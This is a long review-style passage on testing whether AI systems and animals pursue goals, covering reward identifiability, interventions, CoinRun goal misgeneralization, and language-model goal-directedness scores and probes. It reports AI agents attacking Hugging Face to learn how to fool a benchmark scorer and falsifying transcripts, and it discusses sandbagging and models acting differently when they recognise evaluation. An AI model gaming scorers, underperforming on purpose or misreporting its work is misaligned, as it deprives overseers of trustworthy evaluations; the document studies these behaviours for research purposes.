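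Learning is harder to rule out when it is gradual. If a mouse goes towards the cheese half the time on Monday and 80 per cent of the time on Friday, it may have learned the route or developed a taste for cheese. If it has also become better at finding water, learning the maze is the more likely explanation. Ashwood and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they selected similar visits, which left out roughly the first 25 by each mouse.

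A single plan can also have phases that look like different objectives. In the control problem from an earlier section, the best gain falls as a deadline approaches, although the cost function stays the same. If a tester who does not know about the deadline fits a quadratic cost to short windows, the weight on the state will seem to fall from 3 to zero when 0.55 units of time remain, and to −0.75 when 0.40 remain. The multipliers in Jin and colleagues' method guard against this mistake because they account for what happens after the window.

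*Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses different cost weights for different phases of a single reach, partly because people slow down near the target. But penalising jerky movement with a constant weight throughout the reach also makes the hand slow down if it has to stop at the target.

Sheng and colleagues' model similarly divides recordings of people operating a robot arm into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. Each phase has its own reward in the model, but a person who uses the arm to put a cup on a shelf may have only one objective. If separate goals for approaching, grasping and carrying predict the moves no better than "cup on the shelf" does, the single objective is the better explanation because it needs no switches. With four candidate goals under Orseau and colleagues' rule, switches after moves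 33 and 66 would add a penalty of up to 10.5 nats, or odds of about 36,000 to 1. Accidents can provide further evidence. If the cup slips out on the way to the shelf, an operator who wants it there will go back for it, while one following a fixed sequence of phases will carry on with an empty gripper.

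## Using interventions to tell one objective from another

A tester can produce such evidence by changing a system's surroundings and watching how its behaviour responds, rather than waiting for an accident like the dropped cup. Passive records are often not enough, because even perfect behaviour in one environment is consistent with several objectives, and those objectives may require different behaviour in other environments.

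### What perfect behaviour leaves open

Rescaled versions of the same objective are the least troublesome alternatives. If cheese is worth 1 to one mouse and 10 to another, and nothing else is worth anything to either, the same choices are best for both mice in every maze.

Potential-based shaping changes the rewards more visibly. It gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the discount factor. The potential has to be zero wherever a trial ends. Take a corridor of four squares, with cheese on square 4, where the trial ends. The mouse steps left or right each turn, and γ is 0.9. If square 2 has a potential of 5 and the other squares have none, the rewards are:

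| Move | Cheese-only reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Onto square 2, from either side | 0 | 4.5 |
| Off square 2, in either direction | 0 | −5 |
| Onto the cheese | 1 | 1 |

The shaped rewards rank all policies in the same order as the cheese-only rewards, although they seem to favour square 2 over cheese. The penalty for leaving square 2 comes one turn after the reward for entering it, so discounting reduces the penalty to 4.5 and the two cancel. A straight run from square 1 therefore gives 4.5 − 4.5 + 0.81 = 0.81, the same as when only cheese counts. This cancellation happens on every route, so rearranging the walls would not make the two sets of rewards disagree. They would disagree if the tester ended the trial as soon as the mouse reached square 2. A mouse on square 3 that followed the shaped rewards would then step left and get 4.5 without the later penalty, while a mouse that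 cared only about cheese would step right.

Correlated goals are harder to tell apart, as with the simulated mouse that turned out to be heading for a corner instead of the cheese. Langosco and colleagues, who trained it, describe these cases with two terms from Amin and Singh. The ambiguity is "representational" if the rival rewards always give the same ranking of policies, as rescaled rewards do. Interventions can resolve only "experimental" ambiguity, where the rewards would call for different behaviour in some other situation.

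*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains when an observer has unlimited data from one environment. An observer who knows every optimal action in every state learns nothing about how much better those actions are than the rest. One can construct another reward function with the same optimal actions by assigning any value to each state, then setting the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short by any amount. An observer who sees only the paths that an optimal system takes learns even less, because rewards in states the system never visits are almost unconstrained, provided that going there would not increase its total reward.

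A mouse's mistakes reveal more about its reward than optimal choices do. A noisily rational mouse makes errors that lose a lot of reward less often than errors that lose a little, so an observer who knows its rationality parameter can work out how much the actions differ in value. Skalse and colleagues prove that the observer still cannot detect two kinds of change to the reward: potential-based shaping, and shifting reward between the possible results of an action without altering their average.

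*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It goes where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. If arriving on the right is worth 1 and arriving on the left is worth 0, choosing right is worth 0.75 on average and choosing left is worth 0.25. A reward of 0.75 for choosing right and 0.25 for choosing left, wherever the mouse ends up, gives the same averages, so we couldn't tell which reward the mouse is pursuing from any amount of data collected on this ice.

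This ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's effects differ in a new environment, a reward that fits all the old behaviour can give that action any average value there. The proof relies on letting rewards depend on where an action leads. An observer who infers a reward in one environment therefore has no guarantee that it will predict behaviour in another. For the same reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments, which can rule out rewards that data from one cannot.

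### Means that look like ends

A system that pursues a distant result usually has to bring about nearer ones first, and an observer can mistake these for its goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove a version of this claim for MEG, their measure of how much better than chance an objective predicts a system's choices. They call the nearer results "pseudo-terminal goals".

Suppose a mouse can pull a lever that usually opens a pantry. The mouse's pups get fed tomorrow with probability 0.8 if the pantry is open and 0.1 if it is closed. The lever affects the pups only through the pantry, so once we know whether the pantry is open, knowing what the mouse chose doesn't help us predict whether they get fed. One objective awards 1 for fed pups, and another awards 0.8 for an open pantry and 0.1 for a closed one. Any given policy earns the same average reward under both objectives, so we would predict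 the same behaviour from either, and both get the same score.

The general proof uses the same construction, turning any objective about the final result into one about the intermediate result by averaging over what will follow. The best score for the intermediate result is therefore at least as high as the best score for the final one, and it can be higher if the intermediate result allows finer distinctions. MacDermott and colleagues point out that testers need not look arbitrarily far into the future for evidence of goal-directedness, since a system directed at next week's events must also appear directed at tomorrow's. But testers cannot tell from a high score for the pantry whether the mouse cares about the pantry or the pups.

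The theorem doesn't cover a means whose best value depends on the circumstances. In the first section's example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A perfect mouse scores 0.69 nats for getting the cheese but zero for being on a particular side, because it goes to each side half the time.

### What a change to the environment adds

In Kenton and colleagues' full example, the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse chooses without seeing it. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so a mouse that seeks cheese chooses right. A mouse that wants to be on the right, or one that chooses right out of habit, makes the same choice.

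A tester could put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, or change the ice so that the mouse goes where it chose only a quarter of the time. Once the mouse has learned about the change, the three descriptions predict these choices:

| Change | Seeks cheese | Wants to be on the right | Always chooses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right | Right | Right |
| Cheese moved | Left | Right | Right |
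| Ice changed | Left | Left | Right |
| Both | Right | Left | Right |

If nothing in the setup changes, the three descriptions predict the same behaviour, however long the record is. Changing only the ice would show whether the mouse is acting out of habit, but not whether it seeks cheese or wants to be on the right. Also moving the cheese, in separate trials, distinguishes all three.

The tester can also score the objectives on all four settings together. If each setting has the same number of trials, a perfect cheese-seeker has a MEG of 0.69 nats per choice for cheese and zero for the other two objectives, because each of those matches its choices exactly half the time. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones in this way, since a true goal should still predict behaviour after the environment changes, but they leave the extension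 to future work.

### Moving the coin

The best-known experiments of this kind use CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In the original version, a character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. An agent trying to get the coin would therefore play every level the same way as one trying to get to the right-hand end.

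Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks on such levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The trained agents generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so the researchers estimated how often that would happen by making the coin invisible. The agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

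Moving the coin counted against one objective but left several others possible. Each level ended in a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than moving right. The researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right". The critic, a part of the same network that estimates future reward during training, pointed to a different objective. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Across 950 images from the game, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

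A second game distinguished valuing keys as a means from valuing them as an end. The agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and the agent's behaviour was consistent with valuing keys only for opening chests. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

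Such experiments can compare only the objectives that someone has thought of. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that definitions of goal-directedness share the assumption that we can list the possible goals and specify them well enough to probe for them. Langosco and colleagues accept that objectives they did not consider might also explain their results. But they have evidence that an agent can go to the wrong place and still be pursuing something. When they moved the goal in a small grid, one policy kept going to the old location. They applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices to this policy. The path had a negative log likelihood of 14.1 nats as an agent's and 30 nats as a device's, which gives odds of about eight million to one in favour of an agent.

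In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. According to the paper, it is plausible that the standard agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Its success rate therefore may not show that it was pursuing the coin.

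With a baseline this high, collecting the coin is only weak evidence that the agent is pursuing it. Suppose an agent pursuing the coin would get it 95 per cent of the time, and one ignoring it would get it 55.5 per cent of the time. Each coin collected multiplies the odds that the agent is pursuing coins by only 1.7, while each coin missed divides them by about nine. A tester can make success more informative by putting the coin where a character running right would not touch it. Going back for a coin is even stronger evidence. The 2023 paper describes an agent that did this where the standard agent stayed stuck. It had been trained with a different method, which let it continue learning in the test levels without any information about reward.

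### Would the policy adapt?

Unlike the tests so far, Kenton and colleagues' method does not need to start with a list of objectives or a decision about which part of the system is the agent. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the flow, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it is not an agent.

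The method uses two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe what happens in a single trial, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on its causes. The three mechanisms here are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the distribution of the cheese. A mouse that learns only from earlier trials cannot adapt to a single push to the left, but if the tester changes the ice for every trial, it can learn about the change and adjust its decision rule.

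The procedure is as follows:

1. For every ordered pair of variables, hold the others fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. If it ever does, draw an arrow between them. The mouse example has six variables and so 30 pairs.
2. Take each arrow that runs from the mechanism of some variable *W* to the mechanism of another variable *V*. Cut *W* off from everything it affects, and check whether *V*'s mechanism still responds to changes in *W*'s. If it does, *W* matters for its own sake.
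3. Cut *V* off from everything it affects and repeat the check. If *V*'s mechanism no longer responds, it was adapting because of what *V* could bring about.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label *V* a decision and *W* part of its objective. Decisions and objectives that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The mouse adapts its decision rule to the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If the tester makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, so the procedure classes position as a means to the cheese. The arrow from the cheese passes both checks, so cheese is the objective.

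A tester could test the mouse with the pantry the same way, by arranging for the pups to get the same food whether the pantry is open or closed. If the mouse still adapts to changes in how the lever works, it values an open pantry for its own sake. The tester could not have settled this by applying MEG to the original record.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents, decisions and objectives under five assumptions. Some of these are demanding. Every agent must choose optimally after every intervention and break ties consistently. The tester must be able to impose any deterministic relationship between a variable and its causes, and the agent must be aware of the change. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also label some variables that aren't decisions as decisions.

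The result is a yes or a no, so it doesn't measure how strongly the system is optimising. It also can't show what the system was doing at a particular moment, because the tester can measure a decision rule only by watching many trials after the system has finished learning.

MacDermott, who worked on both papers, and his colleagues also object that the definition does not specify what makes a variable a mechanism. They draw essentially the same model of the mouse with and without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that includes them. They regard the procedure as theoretical, whereas MEG is straightforward to compute for small problems.

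### Policies that no longer learn

A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone changed the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. For most systems trained by reinforcement learning, they count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. They generally don't count the trained policy as an agent, because it is frozen.

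This conflicts with how most people would describe the CoinRun agent. It could handle levels it had never seen, and "move right" predicted its behaviour well. But if the tester reversed the controls, the frozen network would presumably keep pressing the same buttons, run the wrong way and so fail the test.

Kenton and colleagues argue that including the creation process is an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. But in CoinRun, the training process and the network it produced had different apparent objectives. The training process adapted to the coin's position, since training with coins in varied places produced agents that collected them. The network trained with the coin always at the end moved right. A tester therefore cannot predict what that network will do next from what its training process was optimising.

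A tester can partly avoid this problem by making changes that a frozen system can detect. Langosco and colleagues' networks had no memory, but a network with one could discover during a level that its controls were reversed. A language model could read about the reversal in its instructions. If such a system adapted, the tester could attribute the adaptation to the trained system, because no retraining had taken place.

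*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. Such a test would change the stored goal and check whether the outcome changes, whereas Kenton and colleagues change the effects of a system's actions and look for a new policy. A frozen system could presumably pass a test for a stored goal, since it can store a goal without being able to learn new ways of reaching it. Turning a thermostat's dial, for example, changes the temperature at which the room settles, even though the thermostat cannot cope with a heater that cools.

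### Attributing a motive from records

After an incident, investigators may have to infer an objective from records because repeating the events would be undesirable. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, considers whether the agents wanted to steal answer keys, find legitimate solutions to their tasks, or learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to learn about the scorer. The attack had grown out of a joint project to fool the scorer, and many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The agents also had a way to produce the answers,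 but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained improperly. These circumstances partly made up for the lack of an experiment, because the agents attacked even when answer keys and legitimate solutions seemed to offer them little. METR also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged between them. However, it relied heavily on often unreliable AI systems to analyse this material, a small fraction of the activity was missing, and the agents had made small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. METR could not query the main model involved, so it could not check whether agents that already knew how the scorer worked would still have attacked Hugging Face.

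## Separating inability from the absence of a goal

A system can fall short of the best possible result because it cannot do better or because it is not trying. A mouse that goes towards the cheese only six times out of ten may care little about cheese, or it may want cheese badly and have a poor sense of smell. The record is the same either way, so the tester cannot use a score based on the record alone to tell which explanation is right. Further evidence can come from measuring the system's abilities separately or from looking inside it.

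### Scoring a system against its own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their score is

degree = (*J* − *J*₀) / (*J*ₐ − *J*₀).

This is the rescaled score from the first section, except that *J*ₐ is the best result that a system with these abilities could achieve. *J* is still the system's average result, and *J*₀ is still the average result of random actions. A score of 1 means the system made full use of its abilities, even if it did the task badly. A score above 1 means the tester underestimated those abilities.

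Suppose two language models must each pick the taller of two blocks, one 10 centimetres high and the other 9. They can measure a block as often as they like, but each reading has a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. One reading of each block identifies the taller one 77 per cent of the time, while averaging nine readings of each does so 99 per cent of the time.

Both models take one reading of each block, so both pick blocks that average 9.77 centimetres, compared with 9.5 for random picks. The tester then asks each model only to estimate a block's height. Model A takes nine readings, so it could have averaged 9.99 in the original task, and its score is 0.56. Model B still takes only one, so its score is 1. If the tester compared them with a perfect chooser instead, both models would score 0.54.

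### Eight language models stacking blocks

Everitt and colleagues applied this measure to eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked through text commands in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. There were four main tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
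|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing possible divisions, working out tower heights, picking the best division |
| Plan and execute | Choose a division and build it | The same three, plus building specified towers |
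| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

In the tasks that involved building two towers, the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

The researchers estimated the best achievable result by simulation. For information gathering, the procedure was:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's runs.
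2. To each height, add an error drawn at random from those the model made when estimating a height was its only task.
3. Pick the two blocks that now appear tallest, and record their true combined height.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and average the results.

Most models performed below what their abilities allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. A forum comment headed *GDM paper* puts both above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70 per cent. Several models reached the maximum on cognitive effort but not on other tasks.

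The shortfall often came from taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built suboptimal towers without doing so. It evidently knew what to do, so ignorance cannot explain that run.

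The scores did not simply reflect how well the models did the tasks. No model did the larger plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built towers about as well within it as they did when building was the only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers but did no better than the others on the larger task, so they scored lower.

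The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. With some exceptions, the order was similar when the researchers counted how often each model measured a single block, and when they knocked down a tower to see whether the model would rebuild it. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. However, repetition is weak evidence of persistence, because language models sometimes get stuck repeating an action.

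Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on information gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Neither remark contains information about how to do the task, so the changes probably reflect effort. But even with encouragement, the model did considerably worse than it could have.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these tests on models released in 2026. Repeating the same tasks might reveal little, since the best models of early 2025 had almost no room to improve on them. *GDM paper* notes that comparing later models requires tasks on which current models still fall short.

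### From separate abilities to a whole task

The method assumes that a model with all the component abilities can combine them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) describes a composite task as a chain of functions, each applied to the output of the one before, and treats combining skills as something a model must learn in addition to the skills themselves. A model that can do every step may therefore be unable to do the composite task.

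Suppose a task has five steps, and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time when it is tested separately. If errors are independent and any error ruins the result, the model should succeed 77 per cent of the time. If it actually succeeds 60 per cent of the time and random actions never succeed, its score is 0.78. The missing 0.22 could come from a lack of effort or from difficulty keeping track of five steps at once.

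One version of this problem is that models tend to do worse as a conversation gets longer. To check for this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation, with at least as much text as in the original task. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length does not fully explain the shortfall. But leading a model through the steps also gives it the plan, so this check cannot rule out poor planning. For evidence on planning, the researchers used the transcripts, in which the models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first idea for the towers might not be the best.

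The simulation can also get the limit wrong because it draws each block's error separately. A model might instead overestimate every block in one run and underestimate every block in the next. Such errors would leave the order of the blocks unchanged, so the model could do better than the simulation predicts. The researchers also excluded runs that went on too long, mostly from the smaller models, and this may have removed some cases in which a model lost track of its goal.

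A model with a low score may still have a goal. If developers trained it to give short answers or to finish quickly, stopping after one measurement serves that goal. The score measures only how fully the model uses its abilities for the objective the tester named.

### Systems that hide their ability

Testing an ability also requires the system to try. In the example with two blocks, Model B got a perfect score because it took only one reading in both tests. It may be unable to do better, or it may have been equally careless both times. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less motivation than long ones. The models measured more carefully in the short task, which fits this assumption, but a model that makes little effort in either task would still get a high score.

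Deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, known as sandbagging, makes this worse. A model that sandbags only on the whole task will get a low score, which *GDM paper* suggests could serve as a warning sign. If it sandbags on the ability tests too, the estimated limit on its performance falls along with its result on the whole task, so the score may stay near 1.

Psychologists have a test for people who may be faking an impairment, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies it to language models. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. The chance of getting ten or fewer right by guessing is about one in 7,000, so a score that low suggests the person recognised the correct answers and avoided them.

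When told to underperform, the small models in the study favoured particular answer positions instead. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) follows up this pattern, which had appeared in Llama-3-8B. If the correct answers are evenly spread over four positions, a model that always chooses the second option gets a quarter of them right, the same as a model that knows nothing. Shuffling the options can expose this, because the model keeps choosing the same position when the correct answer moves. According to the paper, a more sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a model that did not know the answers.

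A tester can also try to recover the hidden ability. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites earlier work that did so by injecting noise into a model. If the noise improves performance, the model's original result was not the best it could do. This method might give a better estimate of *J*ₐ than the model's own attempts.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that models reason explicitly about being evaluated and take fewer covert actions as a result. A high score may therefore show only that a model uses its full abilities when it believes it is being tested.

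### Mistaken beliefs about the surroundings

A system may also have a goal and the ability to reach it, but be wrong about where things are. Arghal and colleagues looked for this in GPT-OSS-20B, the language model whose moves through text grids the first section described. They used grids that the model could see in full because partly hidden grids had given unclear results. In those, even GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends, and the researchers could not tell whether it lacked the ability or the goal.

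The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from completely open to mazes with no alternative routes. The share of optimal moves fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent in open grids to 67 per cent in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves the difficulty unchanged, had no significant effect. One would expect this pattern from a system with a goal and limited ability, although a system that tried less on hard grids would produce it too.

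When a grid contained a key but no door for it to open, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key. Poor navigation alone would probably produce mistakes in more varied directions. The model made few wrong moves in these grids (about 3 per cent), but their direction suggests that something other than the stated goal influenced the model.

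Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. Given this activity and the coordinates of a square, a probe predicted whether the square contained the model's position, the goal, a wall or open space. On grids 11 squares across, the best probe was right for 76 per cent of squares. It placed the goal within about two squares of its true position on average, but was poor at locating walls.

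The researchers treated the probe's output as the model's map of the grid and worked out which moves would have been optimal if that map were accurate. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on this map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That percentage should be compared with a baseline, since a wrong move can match a wrong map by luck. On an open grid, two of the four moves are best whenever the goal lies diagonally from the model, so a map with the goal in a random place would make any given move optimal about half the time. In a maze with only one best move, the figure would be about a quarter. Against these rough baselines, the evidence is strong for grids with few walls, where 88 per cent of wrong moves fitted the map, but much weaker for the densest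 mazes, where 37 per cent did.

The map also describes the model's overall behaviour less well than the real grid does. About 87 per cent of all moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent on the map. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced a blurred location to a single square. When they allowed up to ten candidate positions, more moves fitted the maps than the real grid, but allowing more positions makes a match easier whatever the model represents internally.

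It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes read. The researchers ran the model on two versions of a grid with the goal or the starting square in different places, then copied internal activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while copying every layer always did. The information that controls the model's moves may be spread over many layers, so the goal location that a probe reads from one layer is not necessarily what guides the model.

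### Looking for the goal itself

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found internal activity that affects what a model does next. They gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a list of sub-tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They then identified 122 attention heads whose output indicated the next sub-task. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of a text to another.

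They read this output by inserting it into a separate run of the same model and asking what operation was being performed. Three tokens before the model began the code for a sub-task, this method described the sub-task correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. When they inserted the same output into a program in another language, the model carried out the same operation about 87 per cent of the time.

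A tester could use such a readout to investigate why a model failed. If the readout identifies the right sub-task but the code is wrong, inability is the more likely explanation. If it identifies a different sub-task, the model was probably pursuing something else. A readout that identifies nothing useful is weak evidence that a goal is absent, because the method identified the rule only 36 per cent of the time on average when the model had to work one out from examples.

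The model also seems to keep rereading its instructions instead of carrying a goal forward. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the task description, the model switched to the substituted sub-task about 94 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore shows how a model follows a goal in its instructions, but not whether it would pursue one nobody wrote down.

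Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to detect goal-directedness without naming a goal. They compare how likely a policy is to arise from drawing a reward at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it with how likely it is to arise from drawing a policy at random. They train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If both kinds are equally common and the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that a policy came from a reward, the policy's score is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

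The classifier was tested on small decision problems with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, because policies made for a reward did this less often than random ones. The classifier would therefore tend to give a low score to a system whose goal was to stay where it was. It would also be less reliable for a system that was pursuing a goal with little ability, because it compares nearly optimal policies with random ones.

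For language models, Xu and Rivera instead compared sparse and dense training. In a decision problem, a sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, so a policy may have to plan many steps ahead to collect it. By analogy, they trained copies of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, counting the prediction error on either one random token per text (sparse) or every token (dense). A classifier trained to distinguish the sparse and dense copies by their internal activity could also distinguish copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens per text between the sparse and dense ones.

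The classifier detected a real difference, but the analogy with goals is doubtful. In ordinary training on fixed texts, a model's prediction does not affect what comes next, so scoring the model on fewer tokens creates no need to plan. If each token is equally likely to be scored, the expected error on one random token equals the average error over the whole text, so both kinds of training have the same objective and the sparse kind is just noisier. The classifier may be detecting that noise. Rajcic and Søgaard add that without exact criteria for having a goal, researchers cannot properly check whether such a classifier works.

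Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that probes can find goals in general, because different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, but acknowledge that the type of classifier might explain the result. A network's weights determine everything it does, so they must contain the information in some form. Testing each network on a few examples from both tasks would usually show which one it had learned.

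## Reading beliefs and goals into physical states

A system that is wrong about its surroundings can choose well and still get a poor result. Suppose there is cheese under one of two cups, and a mouse uses smell to choose which one to tip over. A fan blows across the table, so the smell comes from the wrong side three times out of four. A mouse that follows its nose gets the cheese 25 per cent of the time, less often than if it chose at random. But if it doesn't know about the fan and believes the smell usually comes from the side with the cheese, following its nose is the best choice it can make.

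To give the mouse credit for this, a tester has to know what it believes, and beliefs are no easier to observe than goals. A mouse that tips the cup on the side the smell comes from may want cheese and trust its nose, or it may want to avoid cheese and think its nose misleads it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, point out that choices reveal someone's preferences only if we know their beliefs, and that we can't infer their beliefs without knowing something about their preferences. A test therefore has to attribute beliefs and goals together.

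### Interpretation maps

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, begin with beliefs alone. They describe a system as a "machine", which has a set of physical states and a rule, possibly random, for how each input changes the state. The observer then adds two things. One is a model of a hidden world, which specifies how that world changes and what inputs it produces. The other is an interpretation map, which assigns each physical state a probability distribution over the hidden world. Whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new distribution has to be the one that Bayes' rule gives:

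belief(next state) = posterior(belief(present state), input).

Suppose a mouse remembers only the latest smell, so it has just two physical states, "left last" and "right last". Suppose also that in the observer's model, someone moves the cheese at random before each smell, and the smell comes from the cheese's side three times out of four. Earlier smells are then irrelevant, and the map can assign a probability of 0.75 to the cheese being on the side of the latest smell.

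If the model is instead that the cheese stays where it is, Bayes' rule takes every smell into account. The table shows the probability that the cheese is on the right, if both sides were equally likely to begin with:

| Smells so far | Physical state | Cheese moves each time | Cheese stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right last | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Right, right | Right last | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Left, right | Right last | 0.75 | 0.50 |

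One physical state cannot stand for three different probabilities. With this model, the only maps that obey Bayes' rule make the mouse always certain of one side, whatever it smells. The mouse's memory therefore rules out some beliefs that an observer might attribute to it.

Reasoning about cheese that stays in one place requires a better memory. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that stores the difference *k* between the numbers of two kinds of input. If *k* is the number of smells from the right minus the number from the left, and a smell comes from the correct side three times out of four, the odds that the cheese is on the right are 3^*k* to 1. Another of their machines stores the two numbers separately. An observer can interpret it as estimating the unknown bias of a coin. Because the two numbers determine their difference, an observer can also interpret it as deciding between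 two coins with known biases.

Virgo and colleagues conclude that whether a map obeys the rule is an empirical question, since one can measure how the machine's state changes. But these measurements cannot show which of several consistent maps is correct. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether other evidence could, such as signs that a designer intended one interpretation or that evolution selected for it. Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, in which its state gives it no information.

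Even very rare noise matters under this rule, because in a machine with finitely many states the rule depends only on which changes of state are possible, not on how likely they are. If the mouse misremembers a smell once in a billion times, the same state and smell can lead to either memory. Bayes' rule gives only one posterior, so both memories must represent the same belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that if every change of state is possible under every input, only trivial maps remain. Real brains and thermostats are presumably noisy enough to fail this way, so a usable test would have to allow approximate updating, which Virgo and colleagues leave to future work.

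However, the consistency rule allows any reaction to an input that was supposedly impossible, because Bayes' rule gives no posterior after an event of probability zero. One of Virgo and colleagues' machines has three states, which they interpret as undecided, certain of one hypothesis and certain of the other. If the machine is certain of one hypothesis and receives an input that contradicts it, it can jump to another state at random and still count as consistent. They suggest that stricter definitions could require a sensible response or leave the belief undefined.

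### Adding actions and rewards

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the method to systems that act. The observer now supplies a whole partially observable decision problem, with hidden states, actions, observations and rewards. The beliefs must still obey Bayes' rule, taking into account the effects of the system's actions. In addition, each physical state has to produce the best action for the belief assigned to it:

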